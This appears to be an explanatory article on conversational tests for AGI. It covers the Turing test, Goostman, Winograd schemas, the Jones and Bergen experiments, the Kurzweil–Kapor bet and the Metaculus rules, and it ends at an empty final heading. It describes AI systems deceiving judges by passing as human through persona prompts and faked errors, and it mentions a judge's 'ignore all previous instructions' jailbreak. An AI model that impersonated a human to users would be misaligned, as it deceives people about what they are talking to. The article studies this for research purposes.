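# Conversational Tests for Artificial General Intelligence

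## What a conversational test is meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle, including tasks nobody prepared it for. A conversational test for AGI is meant to detect that ability by talking to the system. In the oldest version, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, a machine does well if a person exchanging typed messages with it cannot reliably tell it from a human. Later designers have wanted machines to write stories on request, discuss a newly released film, explain a puzzling phenomenon, or recount how they solved a problem.

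### General and narrow competence

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could not play checkers. A person who plays even mediocre chess can learn checkers in an afternoon, whereas Deep Blue's engineers would have had to write new software. Deep Blue had narrow competence, which is the ability to perform well on only one task or a few related ones. General competence is the ability to perform well across many unlike tasks, including ones that nobody built or prepared the system for. A bundle of a thousand separate game-playing programs would cover many tasks but lack general competence, because it could not play a game that none of its programs was written for.

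The term AGI became popular because of this contrast. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), traces the term to a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud and reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had pulled the field away from its original goal of broadly capable machines. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the magazine that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities work against each other. A test designer probably doesn't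 need to settle that dispute, since it is enough that some systems do well on a far wider range of tasks than others.

Definitions of AGI differ in how wide a range of tasks a system must handle and how well it must perform them. The easiest require only an above-chance score on an unfamiliar multiple-choice test, others require a bestselling book or a court victory over a human lawyer, and the hardest require the ability to do every human job at a competitive cost. Most people would fail many of these tests. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, suggested a vocational exam for each economically important job and acknowledged that probably no single human could pass them all. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* objects to such standards. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more moderate, requiring an AI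 to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A commentary in *Nature*, reported in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that today's AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Two people can therefore agree on a test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Competence is also uneven across abilities. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied their measure to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Half an hour of talk about algebra and novels would have revealed those strengths but not the memory gap.

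### Why designers turn to conversation

Anyone can prepare for a fixed set of questions. Mitchell objects to using the SAT and the bar exam to test AI because they cannot distinguish a system that regurgitates its training data from one that learns and adapts. In an open conversation, a judge can raise any subject, ask why, return to a remark from ten minutes earlier, or drop a topic that is going suspiciously well, and the system's builders do not know in advance what the judge will do.

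One old objection is that conversation is just one more task. The philosopher Keith Gunderson compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* replies that holding a conversation draws on memory, some arithmetic, the rules of games, a little politics and much else, and that a skilled questioner will probe all of it. That seems right about what a judge *could* probe, but a conversation in which nobody mentions arithmetic provides no evidence about the machine's ability to do it.

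The case for free questioning is at its most precise when the worry is memorization. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a stored, sensible reply for every possible turn of every possible conversation up to an hour long. It would pass an hour-long test by looking things up. The computer scientist Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, worked out how large such a machine would have to be:

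- English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2^*n* plausible conversations *n* characters long, and the table has to cover them.
- A generous ceiling on the storage capacity of the accessible universe is 10^200 bits.
- 2^*n* reaches 10^200 when *n* is about 670 characters, or some 140 words. That is less than a minute of speech.

Past that length the complete table cannot physically exist. Even if the ceiling were 10^1000 times higher, the critical length would rise only to about 800 words.

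The argument rules out a machine that has memorized everything, but not a program that changes the subject gracefully or one that recombines enormous amounts of text it has absorbed in compressed form. The judge's freedom to choose topics also has to be real. Shieber points out that if the judge stays on topics the program handles well, the transcript will look convincing to an outsider but carry no information about the program's general abilities. Researchers call this a "cooked demo", and someone reading the transcript afterwards has no sure way to recognize one.

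### The task, the judge and the scoring rule

Every conversational test has three parts. The task is what the system must do, such as pass as a person or write a story. The judge, a person or sometimes an AI model, converses with the system or grades what it produces. The scoring rule turns the judge's verdicts into a pass or a fail.

Most AI benchmarks use very little judging. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a program compares the system's answer with a stored one, and only 13.0% used human ratings. Open conversation has no stored answer to match, so the result depends heavily on who the judge is and what they try.

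Two tests with the same task can provide evidence of very different strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several factors that affect how much success in Turing's game should raise confidence: the length of the questioning, the skill of the questioner, the skill of the human competing against the machine, and the number of sessions. Turing did not say how success should translate into confidence. A machine can be said to have "passed the Turing test" after five minutes with an incurious stranger or after many long sessions with specialists, but only the second result is strong evidence.

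### Two ways for a test to go wrong

A conversational test can err by passing a narrow system or failing a general one. Block's table is the extreme case of a wrongful pass, and a program with a large store of small talk and no other abilities is a more practical one. Wrongful failures get less attention, though examples are easy to construct. A highly capable machine that refused on moral grounds to lie would admit to being a machine when asked, and would therefore fail any test that depends on passing as human.

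Raising the pass mark makes a test less likely to pass a narrow system but more likely to fail a general one. A longer test can reduce both errors. In Shieber's calculation, a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in more than half of all possible exchanges, and it passes if it responds sensibly in at least three quarters of *k* exchanges that the judge draws at random. The chance of passing a system that falls short of the halfway mark is then less than *e*^(−*k*/16). That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 exchanges and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The chance of failing a system that would respond sensibly almost all of the time shrinks in a similar way.

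The formula's weak point is its assumption that the judge samples at random. No human judge samples evenly from everything that could be said, and a hundred chats about the weather are much closer to one independent sample than to a hundred. On the other hand, a judge who notices a weak answer and follows up on it may learn more from ten questions than from fifty random ones. Shieber allows for this too. Which effect is larger depends on the judge and can't be determined from the formula.

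### Measuring the right thing

A test that rarely makes either error on the systems its designers have tried might still be measuring something other than general competence, such as charm. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the quality its designers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a "construct" in this sense is a quality that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. General competence is clearly a construct.

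Researchers use two standard checks of whether a test measures what it claims to. Scores should agree with scores from other tests of the same trait (convergent validity), and they should not merely follow scores from tests of something else (discriminant validity). The second check is hard to apply to AGI because a general system should do well on nearly everything. Ideally, passing a conversational test would predict success at tasks far from conversation, and would predict it better than a simple measure of fluent writing does. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence for their own test's validity.

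Tests commonly lose validity through contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in a system's training data. A contaminated system may recall answers that the test is supposed to make it work out. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, where models' scores dropped significantly on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because of contamination. They say contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. A slower version occurs when developers keep improving their methods against one popular test until the methods suit that test in particular. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private.

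A judge who invents questions on the spot has some protection against memorized answers, but people are less original than they suppose. Favorite riddles and trick questions circulate online, and once a test becomes famous, its transcripts can end up in training data.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues include among these conditions the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. They also say the people should be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Without a baseline, a result of 60% is close to meaningless. If ordinary adults average 55%, a pass mark of 70% would fail most of them, even though nobody disputes their general competence. Just under a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with people. Turing's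 game has one built in, since the judge compares the machine with a human participant, known as a confederate.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

Narrow systems sometimes pass a conversational test and general systems sometimes fail one, so a pass is evidence of general intelligence but not proof. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the rate at which general systems pass the test divided by the rate at which narrow systems pass it.

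Suppose general systems pass a test 90% of the time and narrow systems pass it 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Before the test, an observer puts the odds that a certain system is general at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A pass multiplies those odds by 3, which makes them 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Counting systems gives the same answer. Of 100 such systems, 18 of the 20 general ones and 24 of the 80 narrow ones pass, so 18 of the 42 passes come from general systems. After a pass, the observer should be considerably more confident that the system is general, but should still think it somewhat more likely to be narrow.

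The observer would learn more from a failure on the same test than from a pass. General systems fail 10% of the time and narrow ones 70%, so a failure divides the odds that the system is general by seven, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 28 (a probability of about 3%). People can easily miss this difference when they describe a test as simply good or bad.

With these numbers, a designer gains more by making the test harder for narrow systems than by making it fairer to general ones. If every general system passed, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 3 to 3.3. Cutting the narrow pass rate from 30% to 3% raises it to 30, and a pass then raises the observer's probability that the system is general from 20% to about 88%. Repeating the test also helps, but the ratios multiply in full only if the sessions are independent. If the same evasive trick works on every judge, further passes add almost no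 evidence.

Nobody has a firm figure for either rate on real tests. The human pass rate is a rough stand-in for the first, since people are, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the only existing example of general intelligence. The narrow pass rate is harder to estimate because it depends on how hard people have tried to build a narrow system that passes, and a prize gives them a reason to try.

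## Passing as human in a short chat: Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduces his test through a parlor game played by a man, a woman and a questioner, who sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with the other two. The questioner has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the questioner and the woman tries to help, but she has no way to prove who she is, since the man can also claim to be the woman. Turing then asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

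Most researchers have settled on a simpler reading in which sex plays no part. In its three-party form, a judge chats with a machine and a human confederate, each trying to pass as the human, and then decides which is which. In the two-party form, the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. The three-party form is harder for the machine because the judge can compare its answers with a real person's and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

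Turing imagined wide-ranging questions. In his sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after fifteen seconds, and takes half a minute to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he writes later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

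"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) sets no pass mark. The nearest thing is a forecast that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later contest organizers used this forecast to set a pass mark of fooling 30% of judges. Turing doesn't seem to have considered the level he forecast the end goal. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he guessed that it would take at least a hundred years for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred.

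Turing also accepted that a machine could fail the game because it thinks very differently from people. He called this objection "a very strong one" but said nobody need worry about it if a machine did pass. Accepting this limitation is reasonable only if narrow systems rarely pass.

### The sonnet examination

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a conversation that tests understanding rather than the ability to pass as human. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that the imitation game without the confederate is a viva voce, an oral examination that examiners already use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

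In Turing's example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins with Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then asks whether Mr. Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds the witness of Christmas, and the witness says that he does, in a way. The examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr. Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness objects that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

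The subject is narrow, but the witness needs to know about meter, how people take compliments, the associations of a novel, and the difference between what a phrase literally covers and what people mean by it. The last question tests whether the witness will agree with anything plausible. Nobody can script the witness's answers in advance, because each question depends on the previous answer. Evasion is also much harder than in the ordinary game, where the witness can say "I never could write poetry" and the judge has little reason to object, since most people can't. In the examination the witness has already produced the poem, so refusing to discuss it counts against the witness.

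This version doesn't depend on deception either, since a machine could say that it is a machine and still do well. This is probably the most valuable idea in the paper for anyone interested in general competence, but unfortunately the famous trials of Turing's game have all used the other format.

Turing gives no rule for scoring this examination beyond saying that the answers should be as "satisfactory and sustained" as those in his example. A good defense of a word can also be composed after the fact, by a human poet as well as a machine, and need not describe how the writer chose the word. The examination therefore shows whether the witness knows why a line works, but not how the line was written. A judge today would also need a new poem, because Turing's dialogue has circulated for 75 years and is almost certainly in the training data of every large language model.

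### Block's objection

Turing anticipated the suspicion that a machine might only play back stored answers. He described a machine containing a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on at suitable moments, and said that nobody would mistake such an "easy contrivance" for the witness in his example. Ned Block imagined a machine that also plays back stored answers, but takes them from a vastly larger table. He argued that all the intelligence the machine displayed would belong to the people who filled in the table. Sensible conversation is therefore not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its answers.

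Critics usually reply that Block's table is physically impossible, as Shieber's calculation shows for conversations of more than about 140 words. Block can accept this, because he was criticizing the *definition* of intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, and a definition has to hold even for machines that nobody could build. But Turing's game can provide evidence of intelligence without defining it, just as a doctor can rely on a fever as a sign of infection although other things cause fevers. If every machine that could exist and pass the test is intelligent, a pass is good evidence of intelligence.

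Another reply is that somebody had to think of all those sensible answers, so a judge who detects intelligence has correctly detected the authors'. This seems to me*—*

as it surely would to Block*—*to miss the point, because the test is supposed to assess the machine.

The table is an odd case for judging general competence. During its hour it would do well on any task that fits into a conversation, but only because its makers had prepared it for every one, and it could do nothing once the hour ended. The practical danger comes from much smaller programs that have replies for the most likely remarks and dodge the rest.

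### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

People built programs of that kind for the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's game that began in Boston in 1991. Typing errors helped some of them because judges took the mistakes as signs of a human. Turing had expected a similar trick, in which machines would fake mistakes in arithmetic. No program ever won the contest's silver medal, which was offered for convincing half the judges in a longer conversation that lasted 25 minutes in 2018.

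The best-known claim of a pass came from a contest that the University of Reading organized at the Royal Society in London in 2014. Thirty judges held five-minute, three-party chats, and ten of them (33%) took a program called Eugene Goostman for the human. This was just above the 30% in Turing's forecast, and news outlets around the world reported that a machine had passed the Turing test.

Goostman presented itself as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a foreign language, so judges could attribute its bad grammar to the language and its ignorance to the boy's age. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer about an ant, and in between it asked Aaronson about his job. Another interviewer asked Turing's own question about a spring day, and Goostman told the interviewer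 to rely on intuition and suggested changing the subject.

Statistically the result was also thin. With ten successes in thirty, the program's long-run rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

### Levesque's charge and the Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque concluded from such contests that the game itself was flawed. In *On our best behaviour* (2014) he complained that it relies too much on deception, and in a book three years later he added that informal conversation leaves a lot of opportunity for trickery. A program can joke, change the subject or answer a question with a question, and a polite judge will allow it.

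Levesque wanted questions that a system cannot dodge. One of his examples is whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person who has never considered this can work it out from a crocodile's short legs and the height of the hedges. But a program could also get it right by answering "no" whenever it finds no record of the thing happening, a trick that would give the wrong answer about gazelles.

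His more refined proposal was the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun whose referent changes when one word is replaced. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is identical, so a program has to use some knowledge of how objects fit into containers, or some substitute for it.

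Defenders of Turing's game can fairly reply that Turing allowed the machine to conceal that it is a machine, but never suggested that it should conceal a lack of intelligence. He also expected the questioner to press the machine. He called this person the "interrogator" and, in the 1952 broadcast, compared the questions to those in a law court. An interrogator can use Winograd schemas, but these test only what the system understood beforehand, whereas a conversation can also test whether it can clear up a misunderstanding. For example, if someone cuts an opening in a wall for a window and says "it" is too big, common sense can't settle whether they mean the window or the opening, so a competent partner would ask. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) lists the complaint that the test encourages fooling people among six common criticisms that are unfair to Turing's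 argument.

The schemas didn't last long as a test. The first competition took place in 2016, and by 2019 language models fine-tuned on similar problems were answering more than 90% correctly, though they had nothing like general competence. The fixed format stopped systems from evading questions, but it also let developers train for one type of question, which is how narrow systems usually pass tests.

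So the rejoinder wins on paper, provided that judges really do interrogate. Whether they do is something one can measure.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game far more carefully than the contests had. They had already reported the five-minute results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, then replicated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as confederate.

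The judge saw a split screen with a conversation on each side, one with a person and one with a machine, and wrote first in both. Messages could not exceed 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to the length of the messages, so that speed would not reveal which was the machine. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. A system's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human, so a rate of 50% means judges did no better than chance.

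Two of the systems, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and included information about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o was tested with the basic prompt only. The fourth system was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question. Jones and Bergen included it to check that judges were paying attention.

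| System | Prompt | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, all | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human nearly three times out of four. This means that they could tell the two apart but drew the wrong conclusion. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each partner with a mental picture of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit the picture of a person better than a real person does. That picture changes as people get used to chatbots, so the same system could pass one year and fail the next.

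### Why 56% needs about 540 games

Llama's result is harder to interpret. It won 139 of its 247 games, or about 56%. If its true win rate were 50%, the standard deviation of its observed win rate over that many games would be 0.5/√247, or 3.2 percentage points. Luck alone will often produce a result within about 6 points of 50%, and Llama's is at the edge of that range.

Suppose a system's true rate is 56%, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50% while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The standard formula gives the number of games:

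*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.56 × 0.44)) / 0.06]² ≈ 540

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.06 is the difference between the two rates. With only 247 games, the experimenter would miss the difference about half the time.

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, which makes passing easier in a small experiment. Llama won 49 of 108 games against the undergraduates, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 36% to 55%. At the low end of that range, students would identify the machine almost two-thirds of the time. GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is high enough to rule out this doubt.

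### What the persona prompt changed

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%. The model had the same knowledge of mathematics, history and chess under either prompt, so the whole 37-point difference must come from a change of manner. With the basic prompt, its win rate was not significantly higher than ELIZA's. An experimenter who tried only that prompt might have concluded that chatbots had barely improved in sixty years.

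The judges' reasons help explain this. They most often mentioned linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Verdicts tended to be most accurate when the judge looked at how directly a partner handled questions, or noticed that a partner didn't know something. By default, a chatbot is polite, tidy and implausibly well informed. The persona of a shy 19-year-old who writes slang makes short answers and gaps in knowledge more believable, much as Goostman's persona of a foreign schoolboy did.

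Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines the result. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without the prompt. They also argue that simple tricks cannot explain a success, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it faces. The first argument is convincing if the claim is only that these systems can pass. The second is weaker, since nobody had coached the confederates. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

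The same caution applies to GPT-4o's 21%. In an earlier two-party experiment in which it had a persona, judges took it for a human 77% of the time. Its low score here probably reflects its instructions more than its abilities.

### How the judges questioned

Judges rarely interrogated their partners the way Turing's defenders had expected. In 61% of games they made small talk, such as asking about their partner's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences. They asked outright whether the partner was human in 19% of games, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A game could fall into several categories.) Most of these conversations therefore provide hardly any evidence about general competence, whatever the judge decided.

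Asking about the weather or human experiences was also among the least effective ways to expose a machine, perhaps because language models have been trained on so much writing about both. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen cannot tell whether these tactics worked better or the judges who used them were more skillful in general. Judges' age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict their accuracy.

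Several of the judges who took ELIZA for the human did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Their reasoning was sensible, even though their expectations of AI didn't fit ELIZA, so its 23% isn't proof that they were gullible.

Judges in the five-minute games had to split their time between two conversations, and a typical conversation had only eight messages. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the experiment with games fixed at 15 minutes, using 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and was given the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%, so both language models passed again. Llama had won 65% of its shorter games with Prolific participants, so the extra time may have helped judges a little, although a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. Two-hour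 tests with expert judges are much harder to pass.

### Reading transcripts, and machines as judges

A far larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on October 26, 2026. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Three tasks used language (captioning images, associating words and holding a conversation) and three used vision. The researchers call the tests "Turing-like" because in most of them the judge decided whether a human or a machine had produced a finished answer or transcript, without questioning anyone.

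The study's preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that judges who read conversations correctly recognized human contributions 66% of the time and machine contributions 47% of the time. The average is about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was also about 57% for captions, and it was 53% for word associations.

One of the agents was BlenderBot, which Facebook built for open-ended chat. Judges labeled it human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI, but they gave that label to conversations between two people only 64% of the time. A chat program with few other abilities was therefore labeled human slightly more often than generally competent people were. The likelihood ratio is about 0.96 (64/67), so a verdict of "human" from someone reading such a transcript is no evidence of general competence.

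Results were very different when judges could ask their own questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party test against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and judges identified it every time, even when the confederates deliberately tried to sound like machines. The model struggled with personal questions and sometimes stated that it was an AI, and the length and timing of its replies may also have given it away. Against a Llama 3 model with its safeguards disabled, 28 judges made some mistakes over 188 further trials, but they became more accurate as the conversation went on. At least for weaker models, these results support the rejoinder to Levesque that an active judge learns far more from a conversation than a passive reader does.

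The AI judges were mostly simple classifiers, programs that sort items into categories after training on labeled examples. On captions, they recognized 72% of human answers and 83% of machine answers, compared with 67% and 46% for people. In the conversation task, they saw only single sentences but recognized humans as well as people did (65%) and machines better (67%). BlenderBot was the hardest agent for people to identify as a machine but the easiest for the classifiers, evidently because its text contained statistical patterns that human readers don't notice.

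The comparison favored the classifiers, however, because they had trained on thousands of labeled answers, while the people had usually had no training. When Zhang and colleagues gave classifiers only as many examples as people saw in a short practice session, people did better on captions and about as well on conversations, but the classifiers still did better on word associations and two of the three vision tasks. The classifiers also did slightly worse than people on conversations by AI agents that were missing from their training data, so a detector trained on older chatbots may not recognize newer ones.

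General-purpose chatbots seem to be even worse judges. In *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, Agarwal (2026) reports an experiment in which seven of them acted as judges and identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well AI systems imitated humans and how well they scored on conventional performance measures. Among the captioning systems, for example, GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for a human. This is a reason to doubt that passing shows general competence, although caption quality is itself a narrow skill. A stronger check would compare the same systems' rankings on passing as human with their rankings across many different tasks.

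## Long interviews by expert judges: the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the Metaculus rules

A short chat is weak evidence partly because the judge runs out of time. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, and the judge held two conversations at once. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would have about 180 messages, and probably more if the judge had only one partner.

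The best use of the extra time is probably to teach the system something new. A judge can invent a card game, explain it, play a few hands, then change one rule and ask how the strategy should change. Nobody can have prepared the system for a game the judge has just invented, so this comes close to testing general competence directly. A judge can also stay with one subject until the stock answers run out. For example, a partner who claims to repair boats for a living will find it harder to bluff through forty questions about boats than through two.

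A long interview is a weaker test of memory than it may seem. Someone who types 40 words a minute for two hours produces fewer than 5,000 words, and leading chatbots can process far more text than that at once. Hendrycks and colleagues found a gap in GPT-5's long-term memory storage, but a judge would have to return another day to expose it.

### The terms of the bet

The best-known plan for such interviews comes from a bet between Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), they staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kapor betting that none would. The money goes to charity, to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

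Kurzweil drafted the rules in consultation with Kapor and published them as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Kurzweil and Kapor, or their stand-ins, run the test with a third person who holds a middle position. This committee picks three judges and three human confederates whom the judges don't know, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three confederates by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. A session has at least three trials. All four candidates may invent a life story. The confederates must not have machine-enhanced intelligence, a condition that seemed futuristic in 2002 but would now exclude anyone using a chatbot during the interview.

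The rules don't require the judges to be experts and leave the choice to the committee's "best judgment". But the committee includes Kapor or a stand-in, so it seems unlikely to choose lenient judges.

To pass, the computer must meet two conditions by the end of 2029. At least two of the three judges must label it human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two confederates.

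Suppose that the judges cannot tell the candidates apart at all and rank them at random. The computer then meets the ranking condition 9/16 of the time, or about 56%:

- Half the time its median rank is 3 or 4, and it always succeeds. To beat a median of 3, two confederates would both need a median of 4. That takes four top ranks, and three judges give out only three.
- If its median is 1, it always fails, for the mirror-image reason.
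- If its median is 2, it succeeds only when two confederates also have medians of 2 or lower. This combination has a probability of 1/16.

If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, a computer that meets the ranking condition also meets the other condition. A machine indistinguishable from a human would therefore have a 56% chance of passing a single trial, the same as a randomly chosen human in its place.

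The rules don't specify how many of the three trials the computer has to pass. If the trials are independent, a machine indistinguishable from a human would pass all three 18% of the time, at least two 59% of the time and at least one 92% of the time. The committee could therefore largely decide the outcome of the bet when it writes the detailed procedures.

### What Kapor and Kurzweil disagree about

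Kapor accepted that a machine might get a perfect SAT score or win *Jeopardy!*, since both depend on recalling facts. The Turing test seemed much harder to him because people learn mainly from experience. Most of what they know about their bodies, emotions and surroundings is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. A machine that learned from scanned books would lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the gap by asking what it is like to be human. Kapor also pointed to AI's record of inflated promises, such as those made for the "expert systems" of the 1980s, which could handle facts only in narrow, rigid domains.

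Kurzweil replied that written language can represent all human thought and that a competent judge can move quickly between areas of knowledge, so no set of tricks simpler than human-level intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test. He estimated that matching the brain would take about 20 million billion operations per second (a hundred billion neurons, a thousand connections each, 200 operations per connection per second), and predicted that ordinary chips would reach this speed before 2020. He expected tiny scanners in the bloodstream to help researchers work out how the brain operates, and thought a machine built on the same principles could then educate itself by reading all of human literature. Kurzweil agreed with Kapor that responding well to emotion was the hardest part, but thought engineers could copy it as they could other brain functions.

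Developers built today's chatbots largely by training them on text, without the brain scans Kurzweil expected. The evidence so far is against Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge, since asking about human experiences did little to help judges identify the machines in Jones and Bergen's games. Two hours of follow-up questions might still reveal gaps in the machines' tacit knowledge.

Kurzweil's claim about tricks matters more than his forecast for judging general competence. If the claim is right, narrow systems almost never pass, and a pass is very strong evidence of general competence. Short contests don't refute it, since Kurzweil never considered them properly designed. After the publicity over Eugene Goostman in 2014, he complained of "premature announcements" and maintained that the test was the right one if it had the right rules.

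### The Metaculus rules

Forecasters need a definition precise enough to settle whether a prediction came true. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on a public forecasting website, defines each adjective in its title:

- A *long* test lasts at least two consecutive hours.
- In an *informed* test, every judge and every confederate has an expert-level understanding of current AI and how it fails.
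- In an *adversarial* test, the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.

Expert confederates are a real improvement, because an expert would know which abilities current models lack and could display them without being asked.

The pass mark, however, is low. At least half of the judges must rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, 20% is one person, so a judge counts in the AI's favor by ranking it anywhere but last. A judge who ranks the six candidates at random has a 5/6 chance of doing this. If ten judges ranked at random, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least five of them favored the AI.

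A machine that judges can often detect still has a good chance of passing. If each of ten judges had a 50% chance of correctly ranking the AI last, three times the rate for guessing, the AI would pass 62% of the time. The rule therefore requires considerably less than indistinguishability, and a pass would show only that experts found the machine hard to pick out, a weaker achievement than winning the Kurzweil–Kapor bet.

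The leniency has some merit. It allows a general system with slightly odd manners to pass, and nearly every expert would probably still give last place to a program that relies on small talk.

Another Metaculus question, about the first "general AI system", requires more than an interview. According to the criteria that Longterm Wiki quotes, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can also send images and audio, and it must have general robotic capabilities.

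### Forecasts and the nearest trials

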